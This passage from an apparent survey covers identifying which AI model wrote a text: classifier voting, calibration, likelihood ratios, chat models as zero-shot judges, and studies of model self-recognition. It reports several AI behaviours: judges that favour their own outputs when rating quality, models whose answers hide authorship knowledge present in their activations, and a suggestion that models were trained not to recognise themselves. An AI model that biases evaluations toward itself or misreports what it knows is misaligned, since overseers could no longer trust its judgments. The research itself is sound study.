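A developer can also add "unknown" to the list of labels. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitably designed extra class stops a network from becoming arbitrarily confident in the original classes far from its training data. An unlisted chat model's texts are not far from that data, so to catch them the developer would probably also need to train the "unknown" class on texts from other models.

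Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text, included an "Other" class in a 2025 product. According to *Announcing AI Identification* (Emi, 2025), the product sorted texts into nine groups, with "Other" covering Llama, Mistral, Qwen and similar open models. Its mistakes involved "Other" more often than a specific wrong family. But a class trained on Llama and Qwen may not catch text from a new model that writes like Claude.

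Pangram reported 93% accuracy for the product and later dropped the feature. *Seeing in Pangram Space* (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026) reports 91% on six model families, where chance is 16.7%. This result came from a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of Pangram's detector, which had learned to recognize AI-generated text without being told which model wrote it. The test used about 600 texts, so the margin of error is roughly two percentage points, and 91% was the best result from any layer. Both figures are the company's own, and the lower second figure doesn't show a decline because the two tests used different groups.

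Comparing each candidate with a neutral language model can reveal when a text, such as Text 2, fits every candidate badly. Ko and colleagues used this comparison to calculate their rejection rates, which were very low for recent assistants from other companies. They left attribution to unlisted families for future work.

### Requiring several classifiers to agree

Another approach is to accept a verdict only when separate classifiers agree. Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025), in *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three classifiers of different designs on different random samples of English text. Each had to choose among Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models. If the three didn't all choose the same family, the text remained unassigned.

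They tested the system on 50,000 texts from each family:

| Method | Wrong verdicts | Unassigned | Average false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 1,294 | 0 | 0.22% |
| Majority vote | 1,080 | 0 | 0.18% |
| Unanimous vote | 234 | 2,113 | 0.04% |

The false-positive rate is the share of other families' texts that a method wrongly assigns to a given family. With unanimous voting, 99.88% of verdicts were correct, and 1.06% of texts remained unassigned. Compared with a majority vote, unanimous voting prevented 846 wrong verdicts but also lost 1,267 correct ones. Bitton and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile because a false accusation can do more harm than a missing answer.

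The three classifiers tended to get the same texts wrong. Individually, they were wrong on 1.6%, 0.6% and 2.4% of the texts. If their errors had been independent, all three would have misclassified fewer than one text in 200,000, but they agreed on the same wrong family 234 times.

Bitton and colleagues then tried four models that weren't on the list, using 13,000 prompts:

| Unlisted model | Unassigned | Most common verdict |
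|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 100% | None |
| Phi-4 | 99.3% | Not reported |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | OpenAI (26%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.7% | OpenAI (74.2%) |

The vote rejected nearly all texts by two of the models and failed badly on DeepSeek-R1. Its 99.88% precision therefore applies only when one of the four families wrote the text.

Bitton and colleagues conclude that Phi-4 has a very distinct style. Disagreement among classifiers is weak evidence for this, because they also disagree about a text that resembles two model families equally. Sun and colleagues' results also suggest that Phi-4's style is fairly similar to ChatGPT's.

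All three researchers work for Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text. Their paper doesn't identify the classifiers' designs or the prompts that produced the main test texts, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly.

### Calibration and base rates

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so nine in ten of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Confidence can be too low. When Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 to name the people who wrote public texts, its average stated confidence was 17%, but it was right 27% of the time.

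Developers can correct such errors by comparing the classifier's probabilities with how often it is right on texts held out from training. The correction may fail when the mix of sources changes, because the reliability of a verdict depends on how common each source is.

Suppose a classifier flags 95% of model A's texts and wrongly flags 1% of all others. If A wrote 2% of a collection of 10,000 texts, the classifier flags 190 of A's 200 texts and 98 of the other 9,800. Only 190 of the 288 flags are correct, or 66%. The same classifier gives very different results in other collections:

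| Share of texts written by A | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 20% | 96% |
| 2% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

A balanced test with five candidates corresponds to the 20% row, so a classifier calibrated on such a test can be far too confident about a candidate that is rarer in a new collection. If the classifier gives A a probability of 95%, but A wrote only 2% of the new texts and the other four candidates remain as common as one another, the correct probability is about 61%.

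### What forensic linguists ask for

US federal judges use the *Daubert* standard to decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough to admit. Mikros explains that they consider whether others can test the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, and whether experts in the field accept it, as well as its known or potential error rate and the standards for applying it. For model attribution, Mikros recommends specifying the model version and continually updating the tests, because results can change between versions.

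Grant (2022) argues in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* that experts should validate the procedure for answering the question in a particular case, rather than a system in general. A classifier's high score on news articles, for instance, would be little evidence that it works on a paraphrased threat of 60 words. Grant also discusses contextual bias. An analyst who knows which company investigators suspect may read ambiguous evidence as confirmation.

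Forensic scientists often express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence | A wrote the text) / P(evidence | someone else wrote it).

In the base-rate example, a flag has a ratio of 0.95/0.01 = 95. The expert reports this number, and the court multiplies the odds from the other evidence by it. If those odds were 2 to 98 that A wrote the text, a flag raises them to 190 to 98, which is again 66%. It is a serious mistake to read a 1% false-positive rate as a 1% chance that a flag is wrong.

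Most methods for comparing authors produce a score instead of a likelihood ratio. Converting the score into a likelihood ratio usually takes a separate calibration step with additional texts relevant to the case, according to Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*.

The ratio also depends on which other models might have written the text. The vote was unanimous for OpenAI on 98.6% of OpenAI's texts and 0.05% of texts from the other three listed families, a ratio of about 1,900. It was also unanimous for OpenAI on 74.2% of DeepSeek-R1's texts, so if DeepSeek-R1 is the alternative, the ratio is only about 1.3 and the verdict does little to distinguish the two.

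### Pooling texts from one source

If a classifier's errors on several texts from one source are independent, the texts' likelihood ratios can be multiplied. In the base-rate example, the probability that A is the source is 66% after one flagged text and 99.5% if the classifier flags both texts tested.

Unflagged texts are also evidence. Suppose the classifier flags three of ten texts from one account. Each flag multiplies the odds that A wrote the texts by 95, but each unflagged text divides them by about 20. Together, the ten results are about 1,400 times more likely if A didn't write the texts than if it did. An investigator who counted only the three flags would conclude that A wrote them.

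The classifier should flag nine or ten of the texts if A wrote them all, and probably none if A wrote none, so three flags don't fit either explanation well. The account may have used several models, or an unlisted model may resemble A.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent if the texts share a prompt or went through the same editing tool. The investigator also needs a reason other than style, such as a shared account, to think the texts have one source.

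Pooling results from many texts can't correct an error that the classifier makes consistently. If 100 texts by DeepSeek-R1 were tested, the unanimous vote would attribute about 74 to OpenAI, and the combined evidence for OpenAI would look overwhelming. But the vote would also leave about 26 unassigned, compared with about one in 100 for texts that came from OpenAI. An investigator who checked the share of unassigned texts would have good reason to suspect a model that wasn't on the list.

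## General-purpose models asked to name the author

The classifiers described so far can return only the labels they were given. A general-purpose chat model can answer with any model name it has learned, so a user can paste in a text and ask which model wrote it. This is called zero-shot attribution because the model gets an instruction but no labeled examples. Earlier studies often found that chat models did little better than chance at such questions. Desai and colleagues found that the strongest models of late 2026 are close to perfect at one version of the question and almost useless at another.

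### One text at a time

The test used 2,542 English texts by 34 models that 11 labs released between September 2024 and October 2026. Every model got the same 75 prompts, 25 each for news articles, opinion pieces and stories. Each news prompt gave the topic and length of a real article from October 2026, each opinion prompt gave a short brief, and each story prompt gave a story idea. The median length was 874 words for news articles, 1,008 for opinion pieces and 2,008 for stories.

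Five models acted as judges. Each saw a single text, without a list of candidates, web access or other writing samples. It had to name the developer, model and version as precisely as it could, list its evidence with quotations, and state its confidence. For one story about two brothers adrift in the Gulf, Claude Fable 5.2 answered "Gemini 3 Flash" with 40% confidence. It cited the clipped, aphoristic endings and the mix of curly and straight apostrophes, and called the version "a best guess".

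Desai and colleagues scored the answers at three levels: the lab, the model line and the exact model. They call a model line a model family, but their families are narrower than those in MAABench. For example, they count Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet as separate families.

| Judge | Lab: all texts | Lab: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | Lab: other eight labs' texts | Model line | Exact model |
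|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9% | 99.8% | 35.1% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7% | 97.8% | 19.8% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8% | 97.5% | 12.0% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6% | 58.8% | 0.2% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1% | 28.7% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

An open question has no chance level of 1/K, but a judge can be compared with one that always answers "Google". Google had five models in the test, more than Anthropic or OpenAI, so this strategy would have been right on 14.7% of all texts and 38.4% of those by these three labs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was less accurate than this on both sets of texts.

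### Which lab

Fable 5.2 made two errors on 973 texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its overall score is far lower because it did worse on the other eight labs, whose models wrote 62% of the texts. It recognized 92% of the texts by Mistral's one model, 57% of Moonshot's, 52% of Alibaba's and 41% of DeepSeek's. It recognized 21% of Cohere's and hardly any from Zhipu, xAI or MiniMax.

In this collection, Fable 5.2's answer was more reliable when it named a smaller lab, such as Moonshot or Mistral (right 79% of the time), than when it named Anthropic (51%) or OpenAI (39%). It recognized nearly every text that Anthropic's models had written, but it also attributed many of the smaller labs' texts to Anthropic and OpenAI.

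These percentages depend on the mix of texts. Suppose the three big labs each wrote 30% of a collection and the other eight together wrote 10%. If Fable 5.2 made errors at the same rates as before, about 94% of its "Anthropic" answers and 91% of its "OpenAI" answers would be right.

The models' stated confidence is hard to use. Fable 5.2 stated 40% to 50% confidence for most of the texts by the three big labs, and it named the right lab for all 573 texts in that range. This confidence applies to the whole answer, including the version, so it is much too low for the lab and, for recent models, much too high for the exact model. Argon stated 90% to 95% confidence for more than half of the big labs' texts, although it named the exact model for only 7% of all texts.

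Opus 5.5 did almost as well in other languages as in English. It named the right lab for 98.2% of the big three's opinion pieces in seven other languages, including Hindi, Japanese and Polish, compared with 99.1% in English. The classifiers that Modarres and colleagues trained in one language and tested in another averaged 33.4% accuracy, though they had to choose among eight models.

Text length made little difference within the range tested. But only 29 of the big labs' texts had fewer than 500 words, so the results don't show how well the judges would do on a single paragraph.

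### Which version

The exact model is a different matter. Fable 5.2's success depended heavily on when the model came out:

| Release of the writing model | Models | Exact model named by Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to March 2025 | 3 | 64% |
| July to December 2025 | 7 | about 24% |
| 2026 | 24 | 1 text of 1,792 |

The middle figure follows from the other two and the overall rate of 10.7%. Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts in the first group and none in the last.

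Fable 5.2 recognized the lab for 69% of the texts by the three oldest models (Qwen2.5 72B, Gemma 3 27B and Cohere's Command A) and named the exact model for 64%. So when it recognized the lab, it also named the right model about nine times in ten. For newer models, it usually identified only the lab and named an older release.

Part of the reason is that Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its main training data ends, is June 2026. Most of the 24 models from 2026 came out after that, so their names were probably not in that data. But eight came out between January and April, and Fable 5.2 almost never named those either. The clearest case is Kimi K2.5, whose texts Fable 5.2 attributed to Moonshot 93% of the time, while giving the right version for at most one text.

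### Why exposure matters

To name a source, a judge must have learned which writing habits go with which model name. It presumably learned this from training data that included answers people posted with the chatbot's name, and articles and complaints about how particular models write. This material takes time to build up after a model's release, and until it does, the closest match the judge can name is an earlier model from the same lab.

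This explanation also fits the gap between large and small labs. Machine-written text now makes up a large part of the web, and Desai and colleagues note that the judges' success matches estimates of which labs' models people use most. They couldn't check the explanation directly because the developers keep their training data secret.

How much a human author has published can at least be measured. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 2% of long Reddit comments when the user had not posted in that forum during the previous year, and 69% when the user had posted more than 500 times. A model's stated familiarity with a username predicted its success even better than the number of posts did. More reasoning helped mainly with accounts that were slightly familiar to the model, where Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest effort to 38% at the highest.

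The comparison with people is limited because Reddit users return to the same subjects and opinions, which help identify them, whereas all 34 models wrote from the same prompts.

Time since release doesn't explain everything either. Fable 5.2 identified Moonshot as the source of only 57% of the texts by a September 2025 version of Kimi K2, which had been public longer than K2.5, and Zhipu as the source of 5% of the texts by GLM-4.5, from July 2025. A model may have few users even after a year in public, or it may write too much like Claude or GPT for a judge to tell them apart. Desai and colleagues think both exposure and distillation probably contribute to the weak results on smaller labs' models.

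Recognizing a lab requires much less exposure than recognizing a version. Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 596 of 598 texts by eight Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models released between July and October 2026, after its training cutoff. That cutoff covers only the main training data, so later stages of training may have included some newer text. Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 95% of the texts by GPT-6.1 Sol and 99% of those by Gemini 4 Argon, both released after Opus 5.5 itself. The habits of these three labs' models must therefore carry over between releases strongly enough for a judge to place new models based on its exposure to older ones.

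The same result makes memorization an unlikely explanation, because a judge could hardly have memorized hundreds of texts from models that didn't exist when it was trained. Some of the stories did come from collections that were already public, so its training data might have included them with their authors' names.

### The judges' own texts

Four of the judges were also among the 34 writers, and none of them was especially good at placing its own texts:

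| Judge | Right lab for its own texts | Right lab for its lab's other texts | Fable 5.2 on the judge's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.8% | 99.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 86.7% | 96.7% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.7% | 86.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% | 0% | 14.7% |

Opus 5.5 made 13 errors on the 299 texts by Claude models, 12 of them on its own texts. Those texts were somewhat harder for other models too, since both of Fable 5.2's errors were on them. But Argon made only four errors on all the Claude texts, so it must have correctly identified the author of at least 70 of Opus 5.5's 74 texts, compared with 62 for Opus 5.5. Similarly, Opus 5.5 recognized 99% of Argon's texts, while Argon recognized 87%.

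Exposure to texts in training can explain why a judge does worse on its own texts than on those of older models from the same lab, since a model hasn't written anything yet when its developer gathers its main training data. Exposure can't easily explain why Argon did better than Opus 5.5 on Opus 5.5's texts, because those texts would have been new, or nearly new, to Argon too.

Sol's 70.7% is weak evidence that it recognizes its own writing, because it answered "OpenAI" for 71% of all the texts in the test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never attributed one of its own texts to DeepSeek. It answered "OpenAI" for 57% of all texts, but for only 31% of those that OpenAI's models had written.

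Naming the right lab is also a less specific test than recognizing one's own work. Opus 5.5 never correctly named the exact version of any 2026 model, so it never recognized its own text as Opus 5.5's. When it correctly answered "Anthropic", it had recognized Claude's style in general.

Fable 5.2 wrote none of the texts. It scored 99.3% on those by the four Claude models and 100% on those by OpenAI's and Google's models.

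### Compared with trained classifiers

The trained classifiers that Ko and colleagues tested on MAABench had a very different task:

| | Five trained methods on MAABench | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Five families | Any name |
| Labeled training texts | About 150,000 | None |
| Length of texts | 90 to 220 words | Mostly 600 to 2,700 words |
| Versions it could have learned from | 99.5–99.7% | 100% (three big labs) |
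| Later versions | 70–84% | 99.7% (three big labs) |

The last row is surprising because a new release lowered the trained methods' scores by 15 to 30 percentage points but barely affected Fable 5.2's. Fable 5.2 attributed every Gemini text to Google, whereas ATLAS often attributed texts from newer Gemini models to Claude.

Fable 5.2 had several advantages, though. The texts it judged were many times longer than MAABench's, whose prompts also forbade headings and lists. MAABench includes Mistral and Llama, whereas the 99.7% covers only the three labs whose writing is most familiar to the judges. Most importantly, MAABench lets a classifier learn from only one version of each family. Fable 5.2 was probably trained on text by many versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, so it could learn what stays the same between them. A classifier trained on several versions of each family might close part of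 the gap, but MAABench doesn't test this.

The open question, however, made Fable 5.2's task harder. In a separate experiment on anonymous peer reviews, its accuracy at naming the reviewer rose from 55.4% to 76.1% when Desai and colleagues supplied a list of 3,672 names. A list of recent models might help the judges in the same way, particularly with releases missing from their training data, but Desai and colleagues didn't try this.

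Training on labeled examples still gives a large advantage in identifying exact versions. After training on 400 answers from each of 100 versions, Liu and colleagues' classifier identified which version wrote a single answer 50.4% of the time. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 10.7% of texts. The two tests used different models and prompts, and the classifier chose from a list that always contained the right answer, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

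The results for prose may not extend to code. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, asked commercial models which of two solutions to a programming problem a named model had written. The models succeeded on some pairs and consistently chose the wrong solution on others. After the researchers removed comments and standardized variable names, most of the results they rechecked fell to chance. A trained classifier could still separate most pairs, so the code still contained evidence of its source that the general-purpose models weren't using.

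### When a specialized tool is still necessary

Identifying whether a long piece of prose came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI no longer requires a classifier built for the purpose, provided it came from one of the three. Anyone with access to one of the three stronger judges can do it without collecting any samples. It needn't cost much either. In the related task of deciding whether a person or an AI wrote a text, Argon cost about $11 per 1,000 documents and Fable 5.2 about $195.

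The results depend heavily on which model is the judge, however. Sol was nearly as good as Opus 5.5 at telling human from machine writing, but it named the right lab for only 59% of the big three's texts. A test using Sol alone would have suggested that zero-shot attribution barely works.

A trained classifier is still the better choice for identifying exact versions, new models and models from smaller labs. Its owner can collect a few thousand answers from a new model on the day of its release and train the classifier on them. With a general-purpose judge, identifying the new model has to wait until enough people have written about it and the judge's developer has then trained a successor.

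## Measuring self-recognition against a classifier

Desai and colleagues asked each judge to identify the author of a text, without mentioning that the author might be the judge itself. To find out whether a model recognizes its own writing, researchers have to ask it directly whether it wrote the text and compare its answers with a classifier's.

### Setting up the comparison

A fair comparison gives the model and the classifier the same task:

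1. Have every candidate model answer the same prompts. Train the classifier on the answers to some of the prompts and keep the rest for testing.
2. Give the model and the classifier the same test texts and the same list of candidates. If the model sees the prompts, the classifier should see them too.
3. Ask both the same question, either "Which of these models wrote this?" or "Did you write this?" For the second question, train the classifier to separate the model's own texts from everyone else's.
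4. Tell the model what share of the texts are its own. The classifier learns this from its training data. Without this information, a model has good reason to answer no, because it wrote very few of the world's texts.
5. Try several wordings of the question on separate texts, and use the best one in the test.
6. Have the other candidate models judge the same texts. This shows whether a model does better on its own writing than outsiders do.
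7. Calculate balanced accuracy, and report separate results for the exact model, the model family and the lab.

The wording of a prompt can greatly affect a model's accuracy, but it doesn't always. When Desai and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol whether a person or an AI had come up with the ideas in a text, it was right 85% of the time with a bare question and 97% with a longer prompt that defined the terms and asked for structured reasoning. The same change raised its accuracy at judging who had written the prose by less than two points.

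### Why raw accuracy misleads

With ten equally frequent writers, nine texts in ten are someone else's. A model that always answers "not mine" is right 90% of the time without recognizing anything. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the two kinds of text:

B = ½ (share of its own texts that the model claims + share of other texts that it rejects).

Three invented judges show the difference:

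| Judge | Own texts claimed | Other texts claimed | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not mine" | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Always "mine" | 100% | 100% | 10% | 50% |
| Some real ability | 80% | 15% | 84.5% | 82.5% |

Only the last judge can recognize its own writing, but its raw accuracy is lower than that of the judge that always outputs "no".

Even balanced accuracy can overstate self-recognition if the other texts come mostly from other labs' models. Suppose a test includes 20 models, four from each of five labs. One of them recognizes its own lab's style perfectly but can't tell the lab's four models apart. It claims all of its own texts, wrongly claims those of the lab's other three models, and rejects those of the remaining 16. Its balanced accuracy is 92%, but it would be 50% if the test included only texts from its own lab's models.

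This is why naming the right lab is not enough for self-recognition, and the strongest judges rarely identified more than the lab for recent models. An outside judge can identify a text by Claude Opus 5.5 by connecting its style with that model. To claim the text for the right reason, Claude Opus 5.5 must make the same connection and also know that it is Claude Opus 5.5.

### Ten models asked about their own texts

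*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) put both questions to ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, from the same 20 prompts for stories, explanations and opinion essays. Each model then judged all 1,000 texts of each length.

When asked "Did you write this?", the models averaged 82.1% raw accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, worse than if they had always said no. Most of them rarely said yes. Bai and colleagues report raw accuracy and F1 scores instead of balanced accuracy, but these put bounds on it. The best raw accuracy, 90.0%, is compatible on its own with a balanced accuracy anywhere from 50% to 94%, but because every F1 score was below 0.30, a model with that raw accuracy had a balanced accuracy of at most about 60%. The lowest raw accuracy,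 11.4%, implies a balanced accuracy of at most 51%.

When asked which of the ten models had written a text, the models were right 10.3% of the time at one text length and 10.9% at the other, where chance is 10%. This accuracy mostly measures how well they attribute other models' texts, since only a tenth of the judgments concerned a judge's own writing. The models attributed 94.0% of the short texts and 97.7% of the long ones to GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of them. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves.

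The texts probably contained plenty of evidence of which model wrote them. They were free writing, most of the candidate models came from different developers, and trained classifiers do well on texts of these lengths.

To compare tests with different numbers of candidates, researchers can put accuracy on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 100:

S = 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (100% − chance).

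| Who chose | Candidates | Accuracy | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models without examples | 10 | 10.3–10.9% | 0.3–1.0 |
| Sun and colleagues' classifier | 5 | 97.1% | 96 |
| The same design trained on 10 samples | 4 | 40.3% | 20 |
| Liu and colleagues' classifier | 100 | 50.4% | 50 |

The gap between roughly 1 and 96 is only illustrative, because the two tests used different texts and models. The judges chose among ten candidates, including three GPT models, while the classifier chose among five, each from a different company. The tests differed most in training, since the classifier had 10,000 labeled answers from each candidate and the judges had none. When trained on only ten samples, the classifier had a scaled score of 20, so most of its lead over the judges came from the additional training data.

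On a yes-or-no question, the scaled score is 2B − 1, written as a percentage. A classifier's score is a lower bound on the evidence in the texts, so a model's true shortfall could be larger than the measured gap.

Some experiments, such as Barkhordar and Thapa's with code, compare prompted models and classifiers on more similar texts. In *Who Wrote This Line?* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 and Doubao wrote about 20,000 poems in classical Chinese, then tried to tell these poems from poems by people. Their balanced accuracy was between 44% and 46%, slightly worse than guessing, and GPT-4.1 recognized only 5% of the machine-written poems, which included its own. The models' F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, ranged from 0.23 to 0.39, while a RoBERTa classifier trained on part of the collection scored 0.86. The question was only "human or AI?" The models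 and the classifier were tested on different poems, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Evidence that models can recognize their own text

An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles. Each model then saw one of its own summaries next to one by a person or another model and had to pick its own. GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate, a scaled score of 47. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries from those by people, but not from those by other models. The order of the two summaries strongly affected the models' choices, so the researchers asked every question in both orders and averaged the results.

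After fine-tuning on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more than 90% accurate at self-recognition. The texts must have contained enough evidence of which model wrote them, and the models could learn to use it. But fine-tuning turns a model into a classifier, so it may learn to pick out the style it was trained to choose without connecting that style with itself.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports strong self-recognition without fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read one-sentence news summaries one at a time. On average, it gave a probability of 85% to 88% that it had written its own summaries and close to zero that it had written those by people. This corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 93%. But it was about as confident that it had written its base model's summaries, so its balanced accuracy in telling those from its own would be near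 50%.

G. also had the model write summaries in character. When the model later judged them out of character, it gave an 89% probability that it had written those in a librarian's voice but only 5% for those in a pirate's. It apparently recognizes the usual style of an assistant and rejects its own text when the style is different. These percentages are rough because there were only about 30 summaries of each type.

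In *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (August 2026), St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues tried to explain why such experiments have produced conflicting results. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, chat answers, safety questions and code, and gave the models' own texts and other texts equal weight. The models' median accuracy was higher when they chose between two texts than when they judged one, and higher when the texts appeared inside a user's message than when they appeared as the model's own earlier replies. Panickssery and colleagues got their best results with pairs, while Bai and colleagues showed one text at a time, so the format may partly explain why their findings differ.

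Another part comes from quality, because models tend to claim the better text, whoever wrote it. St. Amand and colleagues measured each model's strength with a rating based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Models nearly always identified their own text when the other writer was much weaker, but did worse than chance when it was much stronger. They also gave similar answers when asked which text was better. Differences in how often models preferred their own text explained 61% to 89% of the variation in how often they recognized it.

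This could explain why Llama 2 failed to distinguish its summaries from those of the stronger GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 was the strongest of the three, so some of its 73.5% may also reflect a preference for better summaries.

Differences in quality probably don't fully explain how well models recognize their own writing. St. Amand and colleagues used the relationship between rating and accuracy to estimate how each model would do against an equally strong writer. When pairs of texts appeared in a user's message, the estimate was above 50% for 21 of 23 model setups, and clearly above it for 17. When single texts were shown as the model's earlier replies, the estimate was within five percentage points of 50% for all 12 setups tested. Two equally strong models can still differ in the quality of particular texts. A model may also rate its own style highly because its training rewarded that style,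 in which case judging quality could be one way it recognizes itself.

### Authorship in a model's activations

Researchers can also look for self-recognition in a model's activations instead of its answers. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (June 2026), Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder had each of four small models read news summaries of one or two sentences, some written by the model itself and some by people. They averaged each model's activations in one layer and trained a simple linear classifier on the result. Given one random summary by the model and one by a person, the classifier ranked the model's summary as more likely to be the model's in at least 98.6% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. It did this well even without the original article.

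Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, compared the answers and the activations of the same models:

| Model | Accuracy of its answers | Accuracy using its last-layer activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 39% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 49% | 88% |

Information about the author can therefore be present inside a model without affecting what it says. The reason lies in how the model produces an answer. Just before answering, its last layer holds a list of numbers, h. The choice between "yes" and "no" depends on the difference between the scores of the two words:

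s_yes − s_no = (w_yes − w_no) · h + constant,

where w_yes and w_no are the words' weights. The answer uses only this one combination of the numbers in h. Suppose that h has two numbers, that its own texts give (−1, +2) and other texts (−1, −2), and that the answer is "yes" only if the first number is positive. The model then says no to everything, while a classifier that looks at the second number is always right.

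Zhou and colleagues use labeled texts to build a classifier that finds the patterns in h separating the model's own writing from other texts. They then edit h so that the model's answer agrees with the classifier's. The model gives better answers, but it is the added classifier that recognizes the model's writing.

Neither experiment proves that the models have special knowledge of their own writing. Ardoin and colleagues compared the models' unaltered texts only with human ones, so their classifier may have learned to detect machine-written text in general. Their tests with several sources used copies of one model that they had marked by altering its activations. Zhou and colleagues separated Qwen's texts from human ones with 99.5% accuracy, but from Llama's with only 65.7%.

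A network's activations can also reveal the author of a text that the network didn't write, as those of Pangram's detector did. A better test would have two similar models read the same texts, some of them written by one of the two, and train the same kind of classifier on each model's activations. If the classifier were more accurate with the author's activations, this would be evidence that the author has special access to its own writing.

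G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a different internal sign of recognition. Five post-trained models each read all five models' answers to the same 20 prompts. The researchers measured entropy, which is high when a model is uncertain about the next token and near zero when it is almost sure. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. If the rankings were random, this would happen about once in 3,125 tries.

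The effect was absent in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and in post-trained models with about two billion weights. In post-trained models with about 70 billion weights, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token lower on their own text than on other models' text. These are averages over many tokens and 20 answers, so they don't show how often a model could recognize a single text. A model could also be more certain when reading its own text and still say that someone else wrote it.

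### Finding the cause of a gap

A model may do worse than the classifier for several reasons, and each calls for a different test:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No labeled examples | Give the model examples and train a classifier on the same ones | The gap shrinks |
| Not knowing its own name or version | Tell the model exactly which model it is | Accuracy on its own texts rises |
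| Reluctance to claim authorship | Compare the probability of "yes" on its own texts and others | The probability is higher on its own texts, even if it always answers no |
| Choosing the better text | Use texts of equal quality | Above-chance accuracy disappears |
| No usable self-knowledge | Remove the other obstacles and have similar models judge the same texts | The model does no better on its own texts than the others do |

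Lack of examples probably explains much of the gap, since GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 improved quickly with fine-tuning. St. Amand and colleagues found that training on one version of the task generally improved a model's accuracy on the others. The training also made models more likely to prefer their own text when judging quality, by a median of 25 percentage points when comparing pairs of texts. To test whether such a model has learned anything about itself, researchers can train a copy to identify another model's texts as its own. If the copy learns just as fast, the training probably taught both models an ordinary classification task.

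Examples can also correct a model's false beliefs about how different models write. In one of Bai and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 cited the phrase "not merely X but Y" as a sign of Claude. The text was by Gemini, which used "not merely" more often than any other model in that collection.

When asked "Who are you?", nine of the ten models named the right family every time, while GLM-4.5 called itself Claude in half its answers. The models had more trouble with their exact names. In one case, GPT-5 ruled out "gpt-5" as an option, reasoning that OpenAI hadn't released it yet. Bai and colleagues also tried telling the models that one of the ten had written each text, which helped very little. Because this hint didn't tell each model which candidate it was, it couldn't show whether the models did badly because they lacked their own names.

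A model's reluctance to claim texts can completely hide its ability to recognize its own. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 10% for each of its own texts and 4% for all others. It always answers no, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. But a researcher who can see the probabilities could set a threshold of 7% and separate the texts perfectly. In Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 claimed almost none of the summaries it saw singly, including its own, but its probabilities still distinguished its own from the others to some extent. GPT-5 wrote in one refusal that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. Bai and colleagues add that developers may have trained commercial models not to recognize themselves, to avoid an appearance of self-consciousness.

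Many services hide these probabilities. In that case, a researcher can show the model two texts and make it choose one, so that it can't reject both. This removes the reluctance but makes it easier for the model to pick the better text, so the two have to be equally good.

Self-knowledge is the hardest cause to test because general knowledge can look like it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, show this for a different ability. They had models predict their own behavior, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. When the models could see the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behavior at 0.24. General knowledge could explain this result, because the correlation was 0.28 when the same models predicted the behavior of capable AI agents in general.

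Tests of whether a model recognizes its own writing need similar controls. Researchers can ask "Did you write this?" and, separately, "Did an AI assistant write this?" If both questions get a yes for the same texts, the model may be recognizing only the style that assistants share. Comparing the model with other models controls for public knowledge of its style, which any model can pick up from the web. Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than Gemini 4 Argon at naming the lab behind Opus 5.5's texts, but it might still do better at telling those texts from ones by other Claude models.

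### How a model could beat the classifier

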